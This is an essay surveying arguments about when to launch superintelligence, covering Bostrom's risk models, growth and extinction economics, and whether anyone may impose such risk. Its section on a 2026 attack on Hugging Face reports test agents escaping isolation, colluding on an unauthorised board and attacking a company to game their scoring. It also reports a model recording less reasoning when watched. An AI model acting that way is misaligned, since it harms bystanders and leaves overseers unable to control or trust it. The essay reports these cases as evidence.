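The best time to launch depends on how long a person has left to live, so an average wait suits hardly anyone. In the worked example, someone with 10 years left should want to launch after about four months, at a risk of 48 percent. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years, until the risk is 13 percent. People who are ill, poor or miserable also have reason to prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose.

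Bostrom concludes that prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off, favours an earlier launch. The old and the sick have little time to wait for a safer one. He argues that people in poor countries also have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

This conclusion depends on the poor receiving the benefits. If the new treatments reached rich countries 20 years before poor ones, the launch would put everyone at the same risk of death, but many of the poorest would die before the treatments arrived. Giving priority to the worst off might then be a reason to wait, or at least to work on access first.

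The best date also depends on what makes someone badly off. On one view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond it adds little. The young would then have the stronger claim, because a failed launch could deprive them of a normal life, and the best date would be much later. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks it seems plausible mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show how much risk they would impose on their grandchildren to do so.

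### Is a 97 percent risk acceptable?

Bostrom says in a note that the risk can also be read as the expected share of humanity that the launch would kill. One reader used this to construct a different case, in which a launch is certain to kill 97 percent of people and lets the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years. The average is 42 years, so launching comes out ahead in the model that compares launching now with never launching. The reader thought nearly everyone would find this horrible. Yet Bostrom's gamble seems worse to anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild.

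Bostrom answered that he had not meant to call a 97 percent risk acceptable. The simple model shows only that life expectancy would still rise at any risk up to that level, and he introduced the later models because the simple one leaves so much out. He added that killing people by lottery might be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the outcomes were equally good. Some people also object to unequal outcomes, and the lottery would give a few people centuries of life and the rest nothing.

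The first part of the reply is fair to the paper, which says that its models leave out much that matters. The appeal to allowing progress is weaker, because if a superintelligence kills everyone, whoever launched it has done more than fail to prevent their deaths. Critics who call delay a form of killing can't make this appeal, since they have denied that the difference between killing people and failing to prevent their deaths matters.

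Other readers objected that the models leave out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the superintelligence. Including such fates would lower the limit from 97 percent to about 49 percent if a failed launch were as bad for people as 1,400 good years would be good.

### Life extension without superintelligence

People might also live much longer without superintelligence. One reader complained that the paper considers this possibility but never estimates how likely it is. A defender pointed out that Bostrom does model a fall in death rates before the launch. Both are right, because Bostrom calculates what would follow from such a fall but doesn't include its probability in the main results.

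If ordinary medicine raised remaining life expectancy from 40 to 80 years, the best wait in the worked case would rise from 9.4 years to about 15, and the risk at launch would fall from 18.6 to 10 percent. In Bostrom's more extreme example, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years would then be no more dangerous than waiting less than 10 years is now, so it could make sense to wait until the risk at launch was very small.

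A commenter who appears to be Bostrom agreed in the discussion that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to justify a longer wait. The commenter added that such progress had been slow and that cheap treatments would have to reach people worldwide to make much difference. AI short of superintelligence might speed up the work, which the commenter saw as a reason for any pause to come late.

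That reason is weaker against a pause that covers only the most capable general models and exempts specialised medical tools. If those tools reduced death rates, people could wait longer for superintelligence with less risk of dying first. But nobody has yet shown that any treatment slows human ageing.

Readers also mentioned cryonics, the freezing of people who have just died in the hope that later technology can revive them. If it worked, people who died before the launch could still benefit from it. According to the same reply, there is a decent chance that present methods already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up.

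### Caring about more than one's own lifespan

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that people want more than good years for themselves. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom agreed, but thought concern for children, which favours waiting, might be roughly offset by concern for elderly parents, which favours hurrying. He added that AI could explain the world to people, who already understand little of the technology they use. He granted that wanting the world not to end needed a separate analysis, which he had set aside. He also said he did not endorse the person-affecting view as a whole. He thought it might be one part of a more plausible view, and that it was worth finding out what each part implies.

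Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, objected more fundamentally that a view indifferent to human extinction was no basis for public decisions. He argued that earlier generations, had they followed it, would have had to stake everything on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments in practice care far more about their present citizens than about people who might live in the distant future. Habryka agreed but said that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

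Another reader tested how much this matters, using an example in which the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. The best time to launch is then after 8 months, which gives people about 1,120 more years of life on average. If they were willing to give up 10 percent of that gain for the sake of future generations, they could wait 11 years, and the risk would fall from 18.6 percent to about 6 percent. They would still be mostly selfish, since they would keep nine-tenths of their expected gain.

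This seriously weakens any argument for haste that relies on the paper. Near the best date, people alive today lose little by waiting longer, compared with the centuries of life they expect, and waiting greatly reduces the risk of extinction. Even slight concern for later generations therefore changes the best date by years. Bostrom argued in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) that very long delays can be worthwhile if future people count.

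### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers a different benefit of AI, faster economic growth. In his model, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of human extinction. Bostrom notes in his summary that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

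Suppose that the AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Suppose also that a year of life is now worth six times what a person consumes in a year. One more year of AI adds 10 percent to consumption and puts 1 percent of everything at risk. The planner should continue until

value of a year of life / yearly consumption = growth rate / yearly risk = 10

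This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from extra money. How fast it rises depends on the curvature of the utility function, which relates consumption to well-being. With a curvature of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, while with a curvature of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

| Curvature | Years of running the AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
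|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4 percent |

The same AI is worth a one-in-three risk of extinction at a curvature of 1, but less than a one-in-twenty risk at 2. Economists commonly use values in this range but don't agree on one. The choice of curvature therefore matters more here than in Bostrom's calculation, where the values of γ he tries change the wait in the worked case by little more than a year.

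The two models differ because the benefit of AI is greater wealth in Jones's and longer life in Bostrom's. With a curvature of 2 and the same starting value of life, even unlimited wealth would justify a single gamble only if the risk of extinction were below about 14 percent. A gamble that doubled everyone's remaining years, from 40 to 80, would raise life expectancy at any risk below 50 percent. Additional years also become less valuable as they accumulate, but Bostrom assumes that their value falls far more slowly than that of additional spending. He reports that Jones's planner also tolerates much more risk once AI reduces mortality as well.

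Thiel's complaint about stagnation is therefore a weaker reason to risk extinction than Andreessen's claim that AI can save lives. At a curvature of 2 or more, someone who wants AI mainly for economic growth should accept only a small risk. To justify a larger risk for the sake of people now alive, an accelerationist has to argue that AI would improve medicine enough to extend their lives by far more than a few years.

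## How future generations change the calculation

Bostrom's 2026 model leaves out everyone who has not yet been born. In his short 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", he instead took the impersonal view, on which it is good for more happy people to exist. He asked how much humanity loses for every second it delays settling space.

Bostrom considered the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own and contains about 10^13 stars. If the material and energy around each star could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time. A life of 100 years lasts about 3 billion seconds, so each second of delay would prevent about 3 × 10^13 possible lives, which he rounded to 10^14. He also gave a higher estimate for simulated people, assuming that computers around one star could perform 10^42 operations a second and that simulating a human mind takes 10^17.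 Each star could then support 10^25 minds, and each second of delay would prevent about 10^29 possible lives.

About two people now die every second. Even on the lower estimate, counting possible people makes the loss from delay about 50 trillion times as large. But someone who never exists isn't worse off for it, so these additional losses have no victims and can't support Andreessen's charge of murder.

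### A small part of a very long future

Bostrom nevertheless concluded that utilitarians should put safety before speed. Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years. A ten-year delay loses ten of those years, or one part in 100 million, while extinction loses them all. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in 100 million. In general:

longest worthwhile delay = reduction in extinction risk × length of the future

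Reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 0.01 × 1 billion = 10 million years, which is the figure Bostrom gave. The number of lives lost per second makes no difference, because it multiplies the cost of delay and the cost of extinction equally. The length of the future matters a great deal:

| Length of the future | Delay worth a one-point reduction in risk |
|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 10 million years |
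| 1 million years | 10,000 years |
| 10,000 years | 100 years |
| 1,000 years | 10 years |

Delay also puts some galaxies permanently out of reach, because the universe is expanding. But Toby Ord has estimated that only about one in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies is lost each year, which is even less than the yearly loss in the example.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that reducing extinction risk has such enormous value. In "High risk, low reward", which Harris (2023) summarizes, he argues that a dangerous world is also unlikely to last. If humanity faces a 10 percent risk of extinction every century, it can expect to survive only about nine more centuries. Removing this century's risk entirely would add one century, so a one-point reduction would be worth about ten years of delay. Bostrom's figure of 10 million years requires assuming that the danger is temporary and that humanity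 will be very safe once it has passed.

### Barnett's two replies

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize replied to this kind of argument in January 2026. He thinks effects over billions of years are too speculative to override the interests of people alive now.

The argument for caution requires less foresight than this suggests. Extinction would prevent everything people might do over the next billion years, whether or not anyone can predict what that would be. The argument also holds for a much shorter future. If humanity lasts another 10,000 years, roughly as long as people have farmed, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is still worth a century's delay. Barnett has a stronger argument if he means that nobody can tell whether slowing AI would make extinction more or less likely. The long-run effects would then cancel out, and the decision would depend on the interests of living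 people. But living people also have an interest in not being killed by AI, and in Bostrom's 2026 model, waiting several years is often best for them.

Barnett's other reply is that if AI caused human extinction, the AI systems that replaced us might settle the galaxy and have good lives of their own, whereas an asteroid would leave nobody behind. If their future were 90 percent as good as ours, human extinction would lose only a tenth of the future's value. A one-percentage-point reduction in risk would then be worth a delay of 1 million years instead of 10 million. So this reply defeats the argument for caution only if the AI systems' future would be almost exactly as good as ours, or better.

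Nobody knows whether AI systems would have any experiences. If they had none, a utilitarian would have no more reason to value a galaxy full of them than an empty one. An AI that had escaped its makers' control might also have goals incompatible with anyone's happiness. Barnett could say that we have no idea whether a human or an AI future would be better, and should therefore treat them as equally good. People could waste the future too, but we know that human lives can go well.

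### Going through the danger faster

Bostrom's comparison shows how much delay is worth accepting for a given reduction in risk. It doesn't show that delay reduces risk, and some economists think delay usually increases it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, distinguish two kinds of risk. State risk comes from having a technology and accumulates for as long as that situation lasts, like the risk of nuclear war while nuclear weapons exist. Transition risk comes from developing something new.

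With state risk, speed helps. The total risk is the yearly hazard at each level of technology multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels:

total risk = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA, and chance of survival = e^(−total risk)

Here A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the yearly hazard at that level, and dA/dt is the speed of progress. Suppose humanity has to pass through a range of technology levels where the hazard is 0.5 percent a year. If this takes 40 years, the total hazard is 0.2 and the chance of survival is 82 percent. If it takes 20 years, the total hazard is 0.1 and the chance of survival is 90 percent.

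Stopping would be worse than either. At a constant extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity would have an even chance of dying out within 700 years. The two economists note that going back to the technology of 1924 wouldn't help for long, because people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

This argument for speed works only if the danger eventually passes, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect growing wealth to end it. As in Jones's model, people have more to lose as they get richer, so they give up more consumption for safety. The hazard rises as dangerous technologies arrive, then falls as society spends more on controlling them. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality followed a similar path. In their model, long-term survival is possible only if the curvature of the utility function is above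 1.

In their simulation, the curvature is 1.5, technology grows by 2 percent a year, and the present hazard is 0.1 percent a year. Humanity then has about a 65 percent chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead in every technology removes about 0.011 from the total risk and raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. This is a small gain from a very large acceleration, but it is worth a great deal by Bostrom's standard.

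Speed has a less certain effect on transition risk. Suppose doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ. It also halves the time people spend at each level of technology, so the total risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 1, each new technology is equally dangerous however quickly it arrives, so speed doesn't affect the total. If ζ is 0.5, doubling the speed cuts the total by 29 percent. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total, which could happen if hurried developers make more mistakes or have less time to learn from each experiment.

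Good policy can make faster progress safer here too, because some precautions cover many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases, for example, protects against an accident at any laboratory. Other precautions, such as safety equipment, have to be bought separately for each laboratory, so faster progress saves less.

*AI acceleration*, a Faster, Please! newsletter article in favour of rapid progress, uses the paper to support its claim that slowing AI may be "the biggest risk of all". It argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of 20 means less time at risk. That follows if the danger comes from each year that passes, but most people who fear losing control of superintelligence fear the step of building it. The article also reports that Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has himself warned of extreme risks from countries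 racing to build superintelligence.

In the model, every technology also speeds up equally, including those that make people safer, whereas accelerationists want AI in particular to go faster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of what can go wrong if safety doesn't keep up. Suppose safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, so that after t years they multiply the hazard by 1/(1 + t)². If dangerous technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total risk is finite and humanity may survive. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. An accelerationist can reply that AI will speed up safety work as well, but this helps only if the safety work arrives before the danger it is meant to prevent.

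The two economists add that their results do not count against regulating the use of risky technology. In their model, faster growth saves humanity largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. They say their paper does not support Andreessen's manifesto if he means that society should never hold technology back much. In the abstract of a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Beyond that rate, faster growth adds to the risk.

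Critics doubt that wealth will bring safety. One objection in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an earlier version of the research, was that countries build dangerous weapons out of fear of being conquered, no matter how rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises the same coordination problem. It adds that if people fix an advanced AI's values before anyone realises that growth is dangerous, the AI may never take the danger seriously enough.

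Another commenter, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, compared the curve to a mountain. If the present risk is low and the peak is very high, it might be better to stay at the bottom. At a hazard of 0.01 percent a year, humanity could expect to last 10,000 years there. Someone who hopes for a billion years should still want to cross eventually. But waiting 50 years would add only about half a percentage point of risk, which would be worthwhile if it made the crossing more than slightly safer.

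### Other dangers that AI could remove

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, makes a similar comparison for superintelligence. He assumes that a superintelligence under human control could protect people from most other threats. Each year without it therefore leaves people exposed to those threats, but also gives researchers more time to make it safe.

McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that safety research lowers this by about one percentage point a year. For other threats, he uses Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice*, which are 1 in 1,000 per century for nuclear war, the same for climate change, and 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks together. State risks of this kind add up to about 0.003 percent a year. A year's delay therefore removes about 300 times as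 much risk as it adds.

The risks from other new technologies are a better reason to hurry toward superintelligence. Ord gives engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, and McAleese adds two further categories of man-made risk, at 1 in 30 and 1 in 50. The three risks total about 8 percent, close to Ord's 10 percent for AI. If superintelligence came first and went well, people might have its help with the other dangers. McAleese's main objection is that hurrying leaves less time to make superintelligence safe, which could cancel the benefit. He would prefer to slow the most dangerous technologies, including AI, and speed up those that protect people.

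Spread evenly over the century, the 8 percent comes to about 0.08 points a year. McAleese's estimate of one point a year from safety research is still 12 times as large. He says his figures are very uncertain, but safety research would have to be far less productive than he thinks before these other dangers justified hurrying. However, the risks might not be spread evenly, and AI may increase some of them before it reduces them, for instance by helping people design viruses.

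The results in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) also depend on how productive safety research is. Gan models an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and building better models. Slowing down does not by itself make each advance safer, and it adds months of exposure to existing models, so it helps only if the company learns something useful in the meantime. In one scenario, based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, developing at full speed carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If the company first spends time on safety research, the risk can fall to 8 percent, while customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. Gan notes, however, that nobody has measured how much a month of such research improves safety.

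### Clancy's break-even point for science

The economist Matt Clancy (2024) models the same problem for science as a whole in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. He asks whether the world would be better off pausing science for a year if science will soon let small groups engineer deadly viruses. He calls the period that begins when they can do so the "time of perils".

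He first explains the calculation with a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. A year of science brings the time of perils forward by a year, which exposes both of them to an extra risk of death, d. Science takes decades to pay off, so only the grandchild benefits. Clancy estimates that a year of science raises later incomes by 0.25 percent, which makes life about 0.125 percent better, and lengthens life by about 0.26 percent. The costs and benefits are equal when

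2d = 0.125 percent + 0.26 percent, so d ≈ 0.2 percent

In his preferred, more detailed model, the break-even figure is 0.12 percent a year. That is equivalent to losing about the same share of the population every year as Covid killed in 2021.

Clancy compares this with forecasts from a tournament on existential risk. Superforecasters, who have a good record of predicting events, implied that engineered pandemics would add about 0.002 percent to yearly mortality, and specialists in biological risk implied about 0.04 percent. Both are well below 0.12 percent, so on either forecast science is worth continuing, as long as a virus couldn't end civilization.

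Once Clancy includes extinction, whether faster science is worthwhile depends on how much the future is worth and whose forecasts one believes. The specialists put the yearly extinction risk at about 0.02 percent, roughly 140 times the superforecasters' estimate. In one version of the model, someone who accepts the specialists' estimate should not want faster science if the future is worth more than 100 years of the world's present welfare. On the superforecasters' estimate, that threshold rises to well over 10,000 years. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. But Bostrom's figure of a billion years exceeds both thresholds, so anyone who accepts it should not want faster science on either estimate.

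Clancy also discounts the future by 2 percent a year, because he thinks forecasts become useless once the world changes enough, not because he thinks future people matter less. He expects advanced AI to be the most likely cause of such a change. This gives some support to Barnett's doubts about the far future. But Clancy assumes that speeding up science doesn't affect what happens after such a change, and he drops that assumption if science itself might cause extinction.

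Clancy studied only biological dangers, so these results don't transfer directly to AI, but his model is still useful to compare with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's. In Clancy's basic model, the time of perils ends for reasons unrelated to the speed of science, so pausing science for a year means one less year in danger. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, progress itself ends the danger, so the same pause adds a year of danger. Clancy also considers this possibility and finds some evidence that better science would eventually make the world safer.

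### The best launch date for humanity as a whole

A small change to Bostrom's 2026 formula shows how these assumptions affect the timing of superintelligence. For humanity as a whole, the main cost of waiting is that something else may destroy it first. Let s be the yearly chance of that, and let k again be the rate at which safety research reduces the risk from AI. If a successful launch ends the other dangers and the future is very long, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

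p = s / (s + k)

In the worked case from Bostrom's model, the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, and people alive today do best to wait 9.4 years. If other dangers total 0.083 percent a year, as McAleese's figures imply, humanity should wait 39 years, until the risk has fallen to 0.8 percent. The table also gives the wait if those other dangers are ten times as large.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Other dangers at 0.083 percent a year | Other dangers at 0.83 percent a year |
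|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 187 years | 10 years |
| 10 percent | 39 years | 18 years |
| 50 percent | 9 years | 5 years |

An accelerationist can count future generations and still want to launch at once. The simplest argument is that the risk from AI is already below the launch level, which is 0.8 percent in the worked case. Andreessen and Khosla, who dismiss the danger, would presumably argue this. Another argument is that dangers other than AI are much greater than Ord thinks.

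If safety research achieves nothing, as an accelerationist might also argue, then k is zero and the formula favors launching immediately whatever the risk, because waiting only gives other dangers more time. But at 0.083 percent a year, those dangers would take more than 800 years to add up to a 50 percent chance of extinction. To justify a launch today at that level of risk, people would have to be confident that safety research would make hardly any progress for centuries, even if it is making none now.

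## Whether anyone may impose the risk on everyone

Bostrom's heart patient risks only his own life, but a company that launches superintelligence risks the lives of about eight billion people, including those who would rather wait. Someone could accept every figure in Bostrom's calculation and still object that the company has no right to make that choice. The objection doesn't require a precise estimate of the danger, but the danger must be more than negligible, since nobody needs permission to impose a risk of one in a trillion trillion.

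### What experts estimate

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that many people put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. Individual estimates range from almost zero to near certainty, partly because people are answering different questions. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Some were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and their median answer was 5 percent. Others were asked how likely the same outcome was to result from people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10 percent. The wording clearly affected the answers, since an outcome with one cause can't be more likely than the same outcome with any cause.

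In the 2022 forecasting tournament that Clancy used for his pandemic figures, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while specialists in AI risk put it at 3 percent.

The best-known individual estimates of the risk are less precise than they appear. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) repeats a list that puts Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google to speak freely about the risks, at 50 percent. But when an interviewer asked Hinton whether he was as optimistic about finding a good way forward as he was concerned, he answered that he was "kind of 50-50 on that." Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent covers anything that goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation, including misuse by companies or states, so it also covers disasters that most people would survive.

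Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, thinks people fear extinction by AI mainly because of science fiction. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, an interview with Mounk, he equated the risk with that of aliens landing tomorrow and said that the real existential risks were biological and nuclear war.

Nobody can settle how large the risk is by counting past cases. Häggström thinks it is well above 10 percent. When a reader asked for his calculation, he answered that he could easily improvise one, but that it would only give his argument false precision. The reader objected that people can't check or correct an estimate made without a calculation. That objection is fair, but it applies equally to claims that the risk is negligible.

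### The attack on Hugging Face

Since July 2026, both sides have had a real incident to argue about. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could attack computer systems. The agents broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test scored them rather than steal the answers.

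The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not discover until the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible. In an essay quoted in *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (The Irish Times), Amodei wrote that the agents had acted as "a fanatically devoted collective" against targets nobody had asked them to attack.

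The incident is good evidence that a developer can lose control of its systems without noticing, and that many copies of a system can work together towards something nobody intended. It also makes Kaplan's comparison with aliens less convincing, because OpenAI had to contain real AI agents. But it's weak evidence about extinction, because the agents were pursuing a good score, apparently didn't try to hurt anyone, and stopped when OpenAI contained them. A system that threatened humanity would have to be far more capable and keep working against people trying to shut it down.

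Investigators could also reconstruct what happened unusually well because the agents wrote so much of it down, as Thompson describes in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (2026). They may not always have such detailed records. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI's later model Astra recorded much less of its reasoning when testers told it that somebody was reading.

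### Asking the passengers

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines that you are in a taxi with two members of your family when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse, and Häggström thinks an AI company has even less excuse for going ahead, because it doesn't know the odds, endangers everyone on Earth, and hasn't asked their permission. He admits that a new model might do far more good than saving five minutes.

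He also compares AI with the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Some physicists had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, but a report on the question ended by calling further work "highly desirable". The report dates from 1946, after the test, so the project's leaders did not ignore its advice when they went ahead. But it shows that the physicists still saw gaps in the argument that the atmosphere would not ignite, even though everyone's life had depended on that argument.

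Häggström asks for democratic consent to AI risk, which would require elections in which that risk was a central issue and voters understood it. He thinks individual informed consent, which doctors obtain before surgery, doesn't fit large engineering projects. If every person had a veto, one refusal could stop any project that affected many people, and the technological progress that has made societies rich would end. If only some people had a veto, the others would bear the risk without having agreed to it.

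In *Full speed ahead!*, his 2026 reply to Bostrom, Häggström asks for the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He thinks most people would reject a gamble between living to 1,000 and dying in 2030, even if the risk of dying were only 1 percent. An advocate of haste could say that these people are confused about what they really want, which Häggström calls paternalism. The reader who asked for Häggström's calculation said that he would accept a 1 percent risk and seriously consider 20 percent. He also pointed out that people made most of history's important decisions without a vote.

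A majority vote wouldn't fully provide the consent Häggström wants. If 60 percent of people voted to launch, the other 40 percent would face the same risk without having agreed to it. The vote would still make the decision more legitimate, as a parliament's approval does for a war. But if most people voted for haste, Häggström would have to accept the launch or find another objection.

### What people say in surveys

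Häggström believes that a silent majority, at least in the West, wants to slow the race to superintelligence, and surveys mostly support him. 80,000 Hours reports that two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. Other polls asked more specific questions:

| Pollster or sponsor | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 5,023 American adults | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more excited or more concerned? | 50 percent more concerned, 10 percent more excited |
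| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, spring 2025 | 3,128 American adults | Should the government keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly? | 80 percent yes; 9 percent preferred faster development |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 American adults | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64 percent said not before proof that it is safe and controllable, or never |
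| YouGov for the campaign group ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Should the law forbid the development of AI smarter than people? | 60 percent yes |

The last two sponsors campaign for restrictions, which may have influenced their choice of questions. Gallup's question is the most useful because it includes a downside, slower development, but that downside is vague. None of these questions mentions that someone the respondent loves might die waiting for a cure. A fairer survey would give respondents estimates of both the deaths from delay and the risk of catastrophe, and would vary both estimates.

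They also cover only two rich countries, home to fewer than one in 20 of the world's people. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of respondents in China said that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. People who like AI products may not want superintelligence, but the gap is a reason not to assume that the whole world would vote as Americans or Britons might.

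### A patient who would rather wait

Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley, writes in The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, published in June 2026, that she finds herself hoping GPT-6 will disappoint. She has thought harder than most respondents about how delay might harm her. She carries a mutation that greatly raises her risk of several cancers, and carriers have a one in four chance of breast cancer by the age of 40. She was 35 at the time, and surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier. Amodei was her mentor when she was a student and he worked in a laboratory that developed early tests for cancer.

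One of her reasons is that she doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon, because trials take time, patient data are limited, and researchers have barely begun to use the AI they already have. The other is that powerful models affect much more than medicine, and institutions aren't ready for them. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5 that month, it blocked most basic biology questions because it feared that people might use the model to make biological weapons. For a while, this made Fable 5 less useful to cancer researchers than weaker models. The American government then barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down completely.

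Fable 5 is an awkward example for people who want faster AI development for the sake of medicine, because the knowledge that helps cure diseases can also help create them. Developers of a more powerful model may therefore have to withhold information doctors need until they can control who uses the model.

By the standard of Andreessen's manifesto, the delay Pierson hopes for could be a form of murder, and she could be one of the victims. But she accepts that danger knowingly, like a patient who declines an operation. Her essay is still weaker evidence than its title suggests, because she doesn't believe she is giving up a cure. She writes that she would cheer for more powerful AI if curing cancer were its only result. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, who lost her father to cancer, also doubts the promised cure in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't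 cure cancer*. Neither woman says what a patient would choose if she were convinced that AI would save her.

Pierson can also speak only for herself. Another carrier of the same mutation, who might want AI as fast as possible, hasn't agreed to wait. No one has agreed to ageing or disease either. If a launch needs everyone's consent, it seems a pause should need the consent of the people who will die during it.

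Häggström's taxi example can accommodate this objection. Suppose a fifth person in the car is having a heart attack, and arriving five minutes earlier would raise his chance of survival by ten percentage points. Waiting for the bridge now leads to 0.1 expected deaths, while jumping leads to 0.05, so the driver has a serious reason to jump. On Bostrom's view, nearly everyone alive is in the sick man's position sooner or later.

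The two refusals still differ, because you are refusing to let the driver risk your life for somebody else's, while the sick man who refuses to wait is asking for help that would put your life at risk. The dying have a weaker claim to an AI that could kill everyone, just as a patient has a weaker claim to a drug that could start an epidemic. Their claim isn't worthless, since we let ambulances speed through towns without asking pedestrians. But the risk from an ambulance is small, and the pedestrians may need one themselves.

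### Roulette and toast

We accept many small risks from other people, so the right not to be endangered needs a limit. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson did much to start the debate about where that limit lies. In her 1986 essay "Imposing Risks", a woman turns on her stove and, through a freak accident, causes her neighbour's death. Thomson thought the woman was permitted to turn on the stove, even though she ought not to have caused the death.

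The philosopher Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, explains why the limit on imposing risk is hard to find. A man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour, and the gun doesn't fire. He hasn't harmed the neighbour, but he has surely violated the neighbour's rights. Making toast also carries a tiny chance of starting a fire that kills the neighbour, but nobody has a right to stop him from making it.

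Even a tiny risk can seem wrong to impose, which is a problem for the view that we have a right only against risks above some threshold. Suppose the man picks one revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet. The risk is now 1 in 600,000, but it still seems outrageous to pull the trigger for fun. A threshold also makes it too easy to excuse a risk by spreading it. If a man dumps poison in a pond he shares with one neighbour, she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. If he dumps it in a river instead, a million people each have a 1 in a million chance. Each person's risk is lower, but the chance that somebody is harmed rises to about 63 percent.

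David McCarthy proposes instead that every risk infringes somebody's rights, but that a good enough reason can justify the infringement, just as a dying man may take medicine from a stranger's stockpile. Smith finds it odd that wanting toast could be a good enough reason. McCarthy adds, following a suggestion of Thomson's, that roulette is worse because the player intends to create the danger. Smith answers with a man whose toaster is broken and who plays roulette only because somebody has offered him toast to do it. His behaviour is hardly better than the ordinary player's, though he doesn't want to endanger anyone.

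Smith proposes that risk is partly a matter of what would be normal. A toaster that kills the neighbour must have malfunctioned, perhaps because of faulty wiring, whereas the gun can fire without any malfunction, because the bullet happened to be in that chamber. This distinction fits the dispute over AI rather well. Accelerationists think a superintelligence would turn on its makers only through some extraordinary failure, while Häggström thinks extinction is the default outcome if people build one soon. They therefore disagree about whether a catastrophe would be abnormal, as well as about how probable it is.

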